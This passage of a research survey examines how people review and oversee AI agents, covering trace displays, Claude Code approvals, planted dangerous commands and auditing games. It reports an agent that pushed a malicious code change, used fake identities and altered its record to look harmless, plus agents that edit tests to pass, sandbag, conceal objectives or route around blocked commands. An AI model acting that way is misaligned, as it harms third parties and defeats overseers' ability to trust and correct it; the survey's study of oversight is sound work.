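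- The citation display gives the answer in a short paragraph that justifies it and outlines the process. Clicking on an underlined phrase, such as "daily tickets", brings up a screenshot with the relevant part highlighted.
- The specification display has a checklist of what the answer must satisfy, such as covering two adults and four visits. Below it is a list of the agent's assumptions, such as that the family doesn't qualify for a residents' discount.

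Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, used all three displays. Each display came with three finished tasks, two with wrong outputs and one with a correct output. Participants could judge each output correct or wrong, or say they had too little information to tell.

| Display | Correct on wrong outputs | Correct on right outputs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
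| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

The figures for wrong outputs correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. The specification display had the best result, but each display had its own tasks, so its errors may have been easier to find. The marking also differed, because "insufficient information" counted as correct for both wrong outputs in the citation display but for only one of the two in each of the others.

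Participants' comments are better evidence of how the displays affected them. People who accepted a wrong output often justified this by saying the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

A reasonable process is weak evidence that an agent succeeded if the agent follows the same process when it fails. The aquarium flowchart would contain the same boxes whether the agent had found the child's price or guessed it, so a person who compares those boxes with their own way of doing the task will find a match in both cases. A flowchart tends to hide a mistake within a step, but it can reveal that a step is missing. One participant noticed that an agent had never read the reviews it needed.

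Removing the process left some participants unable to connect the separate items of the specification into an account of what the agent had done. They consulted the full trace eight times with this display, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Consulting the trace more often probably contributed to the longer time, and perhaps to the higher accuracy.

Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. An assumption such as "not a Washington resident" shows a choice the agent could have made differently, so the user can check it against what they know. In an ordinary trace, the same choice may appear only as an unticked box in a screenshot, with no cue to check it. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had searched for and failed to find. However, the researchers didn't test the specification display with and without the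 assumptions, so we don't know how much the assumptions contributed to its score.

### Faster checking and more false confidence

The third study was a fairer comparison. The researchers combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace, so clicking on an item took the user to the relevant action and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had apparently met it, a yellow question mark if there was too little information to tell, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

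Twelve new participants each checked four outputs with this display and four with the original one. Half the outputs were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which tasks appeared with each, and set a soft limit of five minutes per task.

The results are reported as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

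| Measure | Original trace | New display | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judgements correct | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time to identify a wrong output correctly | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

People who found an error did so about 40 seconds faster with the new display, though the 95% confidence interval for this effect included zero. Accuracy improved only slightly. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each display. The improvement came from correct outputs, because participants wrongly rejected two of them with the original trace and none with the new display.

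The rise in confidence is more troubling. With the original trace, people who accepted a right output rated their confidence at 5.05 on average, compared with 3.64 for people who accepted a wrong one. An employer could have used low confidence to decide which approvals to check again. With the new display, the averages were 4.71 for right outputs and 4.82 for wrong ones, so confidence no longer distinguished good approvals from bad.

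Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this. They prepared the displays by hand and followed the agent's account of its own work, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded meeting it. Users could easily mistake that tick for the result of an independent check.

There are good reasons not to rely on the exact figures. The participants were all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before, and 12 people are too few to measure a modest change in accuracy. In the third study they could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. In a product, software would have to write the requirements and assumptions, and it would make mistakes.

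The models are also old. The second study used runs with GPT-4o and the third with GPT-5. A newer agent would probably scroll down the recipe page and be wrong much less than half the time. But some of the difficulty comes from the request itself. No agent can tell from the aquarium request whether the family lives in Washington or can visit on a weekday.

### Editing plans and debugging agents

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju varied whether people helped plan an agent's work, carry it out, or both. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. But taking part had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that involvement in planning doesn't lead to appropriate trust.

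One possible reason is that a sensible plan can still leave out the choice that matters. In the refund shop, a step like "check whether the request came within 30 days" would satisfy most reviewers, but it doesn't specify which date the agent counts from.

Developers have more powerful tools, which let them interrupt an agent and change what happens next. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), by Epperson, Bansal and colleagues, presents AGDebugger, a tool for teams of agents that work together by exchanging messages. A developer can go back to an earlier message, edit it and run the team again from there. The tool shows the original and edited runs as branches so the developer can compare them. This is similar to asking what would change if an input were different, except that the developer finds out by trying it.

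*AgentStepper* (2026) describes a similar debugger for a single coding agent. The developer can pause the agent, advance it one step at a time, and edit its instructions or its requests to other programs. In a test with 12 people, participants were only slightly better at interpreting records of the agent's runs with the debugger (an average score of 67%) than without it (64%). The debugger also helped them find bugs in the program that runs the agent, where their success rate without it was only 17%.

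These two tasks require different kinds of understanding. A person interpreting a run has to work out what the agent did and what the steps meant, while a person looking for a bug in the agent's program has to find out why the agent behaves as it does. Being able to change something and watch the result should help more with finding the bug. This explanation is plausible, but 12 people are again too few to test it.

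Changing one run may not explain why an agent behaves inconsistently. If the refund agent approves a request on Monday and refuses an identical one on Tuesday, each trace might look sensible by itself. A reviewer would need to see the two traces side by side to find where they first diverged. *InconLens* (2026) argues that existing debuggers, including AgentStepper and AGDebugger, are good at finding mistakes within a run but offer limited help in understanding why behaviour varies between runs.

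Most users have no debugger and have to think of their own tests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes flawed without producing an error message. In 23 of the 71 cases where a participant faced one of these silent flaws, they checked only in a generic way, for instance by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its solution without saying what to look for.

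The supplied example usually works because it does not trigger the flaw. In the refund shop, a targeted check would use a customer whose parcel was slow to arrive, but a reviewer would think of that only if they already suspected the date rule. Some participants in the study saw evidence of a flaw and did not act on it. Their checking improved in a second round of tasks.

### What the experiments measured

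Several of these experiments mention understanding, but they measured quite different things:

| Experiment | Finding errors or judging outputs | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | No | Statements about how the recommender worked |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Correcting a bad price | Predicting the formula's output |
| *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* | No | Concepts, and predicting the next move |
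| Bansal and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Palod and colleagues | Yes | Participants' ratings only |
| Lim and colleagues | Finding planted errors | How steps in the trace depend on one another |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Yes | No |
| *Plan-Then-Execute* | Trust in plans and their execution | Participants' ratings only |
| *AgentStepper* | Finding bugs in the agent's program | Interpreting the agent's runs |
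| *Looks Fine to Me* | Yes | No, but it classified people's checks |

Participants' own ratings are the least useful of these measures. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment rated reasoning traces and their summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, but the study did not test whether those ratings were accurate. *Graphionale* (2026), which compares graphs with text for presenting a model's reasons, measures how often people follow wrong advice but likewise relies on their ratings of their own understanding.

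Lim and colleagues did test understanding, but only of the written argument. A person could correctly identify the step on which the rest depends and still not know what the model would do with a different problem. The written steps also may not be the model's real reasons.

The older experiments, which used a pricing formula and a game, tested most clearly whether people could predict what a system would do. Researchers who study agents have mostly tested whether people can tell a right output from a wrong one. That focus is sensible when a user wants to complete a single task, such as buying aquarium passes, and may never use the agent for anything similar again.

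A reviewer who checks the same agent every day has more to gain from learning its habits. Eight participants in the first Magentic-UI study expected that, with more time, they could build a mental model of what the agent could do and focus their checks accordingly. After several runs like the aquarium one, a researcher could ask such reviewers what the agent would do at a zoo whose website lists no price for children. Those who had noticed the agent's earlier guesses should predict that it would guess again, and would know to look up the price themselves.

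## Records and field studies of AI review tools in use

People who work with the same agent every day have far more chance to learn how it behaves than participants who see a few of its runs in a laboratory. Companies can count how often these people approve, refuse or interrupt the agent's actions over months, and a few researchers have surveyed reviewers or followed them at work. The companies' records cover many more people than any experiment, but they consist mostly of clicks, so what the reviewers understood has to be inferred.

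### Approvals in Claude Code

In August 2026 Anthropic took the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users were clicking by reflex. The rate alone doesn't show that, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who looked only for danger would approve 99.9%. Users would then have refused most of the remaining 3% for other reasons, such as disliking the agent's approach to the task.

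The figure also excludes actions that users had approved in advance. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 62% of users had switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

A survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), *From Delegation to Action Approval*, gives more direct evidence of inattention. It covered 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. They were careful with the code, which would stay in their project, but less careful with actions such as reading a file, which may not change the code.

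Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or other worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without checking them closely. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

Salerno and colleagues warn tool designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because reviewers may be approving out of fatigue. Designers who add a "don't ask again" button do treat approval as a stable preference, since the button can turn a tired reviewer's single click into a standing rule.

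### A thousand planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice dangerous commands. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

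Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated check that replaces most prompts in Claude Code's auto mode. The company published both totals and the number of commands that only one side blocked. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

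People blocked 13.6% of the commands and the check blocked 89.0%. If either could stop a command, together they would have blocked 943 (the check's 937 plus 6 that only people blocked), or 89.6%. Adding a person to the check would therefore have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. At their 13.6% catch rate, they would have caught about 16. This suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to catch, though one or two awkward commands could account for the gap if the vendor used only a few different ones. A second reviewer is most useful when they make different mistakes from the first, but these testers missed most of the commands that the check missed.

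The number of prompts people must read to make those six catches depends on how rare dangerous commands are. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, they would have to read about 1,053,000 prompts, or roughly 175,000 per catch. A single catch could still matter a great deal if the command would have wiped a company's database, but it is hard to imagine anyone reading that many prompts with care.

The testers' attention seemed to fade. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Bainbridge would have predicted this for people watching a display where almost nothing happens. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and some testers may have reached their fiftieth prompt because they approved things quickly.

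Salerno and colleagues describe a separate experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most actions that overstepped the agent's task went ahead because a person explicitly approved them. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked even less than approving each action individually, so deciding earlier isn't necessarily an improvement.

There are several reasons to be careful with Anthropic's numbers. The testers had no project of their own to lose and were paid to get through a task, so they may have cared less than a developer would at work. Knowing they were being evaluated could instead have made them care more. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells the product and says that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes than those who don't.

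The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions, this is weak evidence that the mode caused the difference, though the difference is in the same direction as in the test.

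Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepted on his blog that confirmation fatigue is real, but he noted that the check had still missed 11% of the commands and wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. In his example, instructions tell an agent to fetch some files before running the tests, using a package that secretly steals data. The command would look like routine setup, and reading the confirmation prompt more carefully wouldn't help much because it doesn't display the program that does the harm.

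Blocking a command also doesn't measure understanding. The people running the study planted the commands, so the agent's behaviour didn't cause them. A tester could block one by recognising a dangerous pattern, without knowing how the agent worked. Testers who knew the agent well might have been more surprised by a planted command and so more likely to block it, but the published results don't separate testers by how well they knew the agent.

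The automated check therefore looks much better than routine prompts at stopping dangerous commands. But when it blocks something, the agent usually finds another route by itself, and the user may never think about the failure or learn from it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Users who haven't read a prompt for weeks then start getting them again just when the agent keeps trying things it shouldn't. This resembles the handover that worried Bainbridge, although the agent, unlike a chemical plant, will wait for an answer.

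Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be more sensible than the test results suggest, because someone who turns the prompts on for one risky job has a reason to read them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves most work to auto mode but verifies each step by hand when a session touches the company's live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Vorwerck does not report how many mistakes either engineer catches.

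### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic presents this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. The interface could well be part of the reason, because a plan describes the whole approach in ordinary language before the work starts, while a permission request interrupts the work with a single command in technical notation.

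But the two kinds of rejection differ. According to Anthropic's manual, users turn down a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling the agent what to change. A user who likes the plan but wants one more step would choose the same option as a user who thinks the whole idea is dangerous. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an approach. Without that distinction, the 39% is difficult to interpret.

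Plans also contain more to object to. Suppose that a plan involves 16 separate choices, and that a user objects to each one 3% of the time, the same rate as for commands. The user would accept the whole plan only if all 16 were acceptable:

share of plans rejected = 1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

The number 16 is made up to fit, and real objections wouldn't be independent of one another. Still, the arithmetic shows that the gap could arise even if people examined each choice in a plan no more closely than each command.

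People also care more about some choices than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Whatever interface they use, the owner of the refund shop will have firm views on how long customers get to return a parcel and probably none on which file the agent should open first.

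Finally, many users who see a plan have asked for one by switching to a mode in which the agent proposes changes before making them. These users presumably intend to read the plan.

A study could separate these explanations by showing the same bad choice, such as counting the 30 days from the order, to some users as a line in a plan and to others as an edit awaiting approval. The existing figures don't show that people catch mistakes in plans, because nobody deliberately put any in.

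### From approving steps to interrupting

Approving each step is only one way to supervise an agent, and people seem to move away from it as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among the more experienced. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops.)

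Anthropic concludes that experienced users still exercise oversight, but have shifted from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. An interruption is better evidence of attention than an approval, because the user has to notice something before interrupting.

Anthropic's later study found that a typical session has about four turns of around ten actions each, or about 40 actions. If new users interrupt 5% of turns and experienced users 9%, a new user would interrupt about once every five sessions (4 × 0.05 = 0.2 per session) and an experienced user about once every three (4 × 0.09 = 0.36). The Decoder, a technology news site, summed up the findings by saying that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often, which also seems a fair reading.

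The reasons for interrupting are more informative than the rate. A model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Smaller groups of users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted.

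Some users in the first group may have worked out why the agent was going wrong. A developer who stops the shop's agent to say "the delivery date is in the other table" has found a cause and removed it. But a developer who says "no, that one should be a refund" is only editing the output, and would probably be put in the same category.

Factors other than experience might explain the whole trend. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default setting pushed new users towards approvals. The figures also cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, five months before the study came out. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have supervised their agents differently from the start.

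The pattern may not last either. Somebody has to be watching to interrupt, and Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the previous default. The engineer at Nuro often runs three or four sessions at once. He started one at 10 p.m. and found three finished code changes in the morning. For work like this, the reviewer again checks a result without having seen how it was produced.

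These records also offer evidence on how much the tool matters. Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy people granted their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. In Anthropic's study of expertise, when a session ran into trouble, people whom the model rated as experts in the task reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without any code written in 19% of these sessions, and everyone else in 5–7%.

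This makes it unlikely that the screen alone determines how well people oversee an agent. Expertise here meant knowledge of the subject, such as an accountant's knowledge of which rules a script must enforce, and didn't require knowledge of programming or of the agent. However, the comparison is partly circular, because one sign the model used to identify experts was that they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them.

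### A malicious code change that people stopped

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents access to the open internet and turned off the filters that normally block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

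In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

AISI also mentions a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment. This was probably the student in SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The article, which follows a Reuters report, says a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer about the code, and the agent then used a fake account to try to discredit the student.

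This case shows that people can stop a dangerous action by an AI agent, but the conditions were quite unlike those of a permission prompt. The maintainer hadn't asked for the change and had no task waiting on it. The whole change was open to inspection, strangers could comment on it, and anyone suspicious could run the code somewhere safe. Any of these conditions might explain why the action was stopped, and a single case can't show which. It also can't provide a success rate, because a similar change that a tired maintainer accepted might never be discovered. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

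The maintainer and the student only had to recognise that the code was harmful to refuse it; they didn't need to know why the agent had written it. AISI had to find the cause, and its staff had the full record of every run. They found that in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. In other runs, an agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed, so the faulty prompt can be only part of the cause. Even with complete traces and a team of specialists, AISI also couldn't establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

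The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but the records were of no use until staff had a reason to open them. AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and is now introducing some.

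### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

None of this evidence comes from following the same reviewers as they changed tools. Cedric Faas and colleagues came closest, in two studies of people who oversee AI in university teaching.

The first was the set of co-design workshops on AI grading. Participants had less than 15 seconds for each answer, so their first instinct, to regrade everything, could not have worked. One of the better approaches they came up with later was to learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses and check where it was likely to fail, such as on unusual answers or those with zero or full marks.

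Faas and colleagues drew four requirements for a review tool from these discussions. Reviewers wanted to understand their own role, understand the AI, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other people. One participant connected the first two, saying it was difficult to focus on overseeing a system when you had so little information about it. If that is right, a screen that shows nothing about the system encourages people to redo its work instead of overseeing it. But this was one person's impression after a short exercise.

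The second study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors for a semester on a statistics course in which 159 students used an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five of the students' conversations with the assistant every week and write feedback on how it should have behaved. A researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings, and the tutors filled in four questionnaires and held workshops after six and twelve weeks.

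At the first workshop the tutors called the work boring, tedious and tiring. They brought it up less and less in their weekly meetings. Practice didn't make them feel much more competent, since only one tutor's ratings of mastery clearly rose between weeks 5 and 9. (Mastery here covers understanding the AI, knowing what the job is and getting feedback on how well one does it.)

In week 9 the researchers made six changes:

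| Change | How the tutors responded |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Valued the control and found the work more stimulating |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Valued the sense of community |
| Comments on the feedback they had written | Liked them, but wanted them sooner and more often |
| A way to save conversations for later | Said little about it, though one used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |
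| Messages to students | Used them to intervene more directly, in one case to correct the AI |
| New instructions for the assistant, based on their feedback | Wanted this to happen continuously |

After that, ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. At the second workshop, the tutors also understood more clearly that their work was meant to improve the assistant for future students. One said that the sharing page gave "more understanding of the system itself", but another still felt they knew too little about the AI to intervene effectively.

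The screen can't be credited with all of these results. All six changes were introduced together, and the sixth was to the assistant, which now gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints. The study had no comparison group, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new version. Some ratings also got worse. Although the tutors had praised the sharing page, all but one rated the task as no more connected to other people than before, or less so. Faas and colleagues suspect that the page made the tutors notice what had been missing.

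Nobody tested whether the tutors could predict what the assistant would say, so "mastery" here describes only how they felt. At least one tutor noticed the change in the assistant's behaviour, though.

Two problems remained after the redesign. One was that tutors couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. The researchers used it to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to establish its quality before exposing students to changes based on it. This was a reasonable precaution, but it kept the tutors from learning how the assistant worked in the usual way, which Bainbridge described as acting on an idea and seeing whether it succeeds. A tutor who suspected that the assistant gave away answers whenever a student sounded frustrated could only write a comment and open the next conversation. A Claude Code user with a similar suspicion could interrupt, give a new instruction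 and see the result within a minute. A better comment box wouldn't have solved this, because the tutors needed to see how their comments changed the assistant.

The other problem was that nobody had settled how the assistant should behave. One tutor realised they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and "the opposite" as a problem in another. Tutors wanted a shared standard, partly out of fairness. Faas and colleagues point out that an interface can show reviewers where they disagree and give them a place to discuss it, but the teaching team or the developer has to decide how the assistant should behave. Otherwise, the decision is left to whichever tutor opens the conversation.

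Faas and colleagues also see a danger in making oversight more instructive. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's conversations, and a reviewer who learns from a system may come to judge it by the system's own standards. The danger is real when reviewers are still students, as these were. It seems smaller for reviewers with a separate standard, such as a forecaster who knows thoroughly how a weather model behaves but can still check its predictions against a thermometer. The tutors lacked such a standard because the course hadn't decided how much help was too much, so even a tutor who could predict every hint the assistant would give couldn't say which hints were errors.

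## Auditing exercises that gave investigators different tools

The tutors had no agreed standard, so nobody could check their judgement against a right answer. Auditing exercises do have a right answer, because the organisers train a language model to behave in some odd or harmful way and then give it to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is. These investigators are reviewers who have to explain a model rather than get through a queue, and they often have days to do it.

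### Searching many transcripts

An agent can produce thousands of transcripts, far more than anyone will read. Docent, a tool from the AI research lab Transluce, uses language models to read them. The investigator writes a rubric, which is a question to answer for every transcript. In one of Transluce's examples, the question is whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist and, if so, what it was looking for and why. A model answers the question for each transcript separately, and Docent then groups the answers by root cause. Inspect Scout, from the UK AI Security Institute, is similar. Its "scanners" search thousands of transcripts at once for something specific, such as a refusal.

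These tools let a person look for what a set of errors has in common. In the refund shop, a rubric could record whether the agent refused a request as late and which dates it mentioned. The 40 wrong refusals might then appear in one group for a reviewer to see together, but somebody has to think of the rubric first. A label such as "counted from the order date" would also be only a guess by the model that read the transcripts, because nobody has changed a date to see whether the refusal goes away.

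Investigators who use the current version of Docent have a second AI system to check, because a coding agent plans the whole analysis. Transluce advises users to review that plan to verify the report's claims and see how the agent interpreted their instructions. Each step can cite only the material it received directly, so a conclusion based on summaries can't cite the underlying transcripts. An investigator who never opens those transcripts is starting from the agent's draft.

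### Probing a model with new situations

Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, creates new transcripts instead of searching old ones. An audit has four steps:

1. The investigator writes "seed instructions" that describe a situation to test, or picks from the 170 or more that Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now supplies.
2. An "auditor" model acts out the situation with the model under test. It can play the user, invent software tools and make up their results, or write the opening words of the model's answer.
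3. The auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A "judge" model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception, and people read the most interesting ones and revise the seeds.

Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Petri is useful for finding causes because the auditor can roll back a conversation, keeping the start and changing what comes next. But the auditor improvises, so two conversations may differ in several ways at once, and the scores don't show which difference mattered. The audit also covers only the situations that somebody described or the auditor found by chance. A model may act differently if it recognises a test, so Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic in a later version.

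In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated a stricter kind of probing. An AI investigator reads 30 answers to the same prompt and picks out an unexpected behaviour. It then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour appears after each one.

In one case, Google's Gemma model had to explain a short function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the arithmetic gives 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, only one answer in 30 contained the mistake, so the original names had evidently caused most of the errors.

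A person who knows this can predict new cases, for instance that "upper" and "lower" will cause the same trouble, which they did. A complete investigation costs one or two dollars, but it explains the behaviour only in terms of the prompt. The mechanism inside Gemma that gives names more weight than arithmetic remains unknown, as does its origin in training.

### Displaying a model's internal activity

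A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between reading a prompt and producing a word. Interpretability displays turn these into something a person can read. A sparse autoencoder, for example, breaks an activation into a small number of "features", each with a short label, usually written by another model. The investigator picks a word in the transcript and sees which features were active there. The Jacobian lens lists concepts that the model represents partway through its computation. Some of its readings are noise, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) report reducing it.

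Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of its earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". In the newer method, one copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

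That training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or true. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. The researchers backed up these findings with other methods.

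The displays let a person investigate what a model was representing when it wrote a particular line, which a trace may not reveal. The refund shop's coding agent, for example, edited a test just after failing it. A description containing "making the test pass" would be more worrying than one containing "outdated rule". But both ideas could easily be present, and neither has to be the reason for the edit. To find the reason, the investigator has to change something. Steering tools add numbers to the activations to strengthen a concept, and the investigator then compares the model's answers with and without the change.

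### The 2025 auditing game

In the best-known exercise with human investigators, published in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was to please the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

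Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques used in the game. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the teams' success to inspecting the features that became active. The game also introduced a simpler technique, in which the investigator asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

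Finding a model's objective is a better sign of understanding than finding a single odd behaviour. Someone who knows that a model's objective is to get high ratings from its grader has a causal mental model they can use to predict its behaviour in untested situations. The result shows that people can sometimes identify the objective even when the model has learned to hide it.

An exercise with four teams can't show how much any one tool contributed. Suppose the team that failed was also the only one without a particular tool. If the tool made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was still a one in four chance that it would be that team. Teams also differ in skill and luck, and they can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

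Later researchers got around the last problem by replacing the people with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. Trenton Bricken and colleagues did this with the model from the original game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, on an automated benchmark with a deliberately misaligned model, agents given text descriptions of the model's activations outperformed agents without them. Some succeeded without access to the model's training data. That is a meaningful test because the training data might contain the examples that taught the behaviour, and an investigator could find those without learning much from the model itself.

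### A game the investigators lost

Human investigators did much worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could. A team of three or four people received five models, two of which sandbagged under certain conditions. The other three were harmless, but the organisers could give any of the five distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

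The team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, identifying one of the two sandbaggers but missing the other and wrongly accusing all three harmless models. Calling every model harmless would have been right for three of the five, but would have missed both sandbaggers.

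The team relied too heavily on transcripts, where the harmless models' habits looked suspicious. The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms, and the team found their output hard to read and calibrate. The investigators therefore had no sound way to tell the good evidence from the bad. A clearer display might have helped, but it would have needed to show how the probes behaved on models known to be harmless but with equally odd habits.

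In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored the sandbaggers to their full ability. This exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, but it also improved some harmless models, and the team's final score was still only two out of five. As with the renamed inputs, the team learned most by changing something and seeing what happened.

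In this exercise, one team faced models designed to fool it. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from the exercise.

### Good evidence, no better investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger benchmark, with AI investigators in place of people. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in two ways each. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models, one for each combination.

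The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Additional tool | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
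| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

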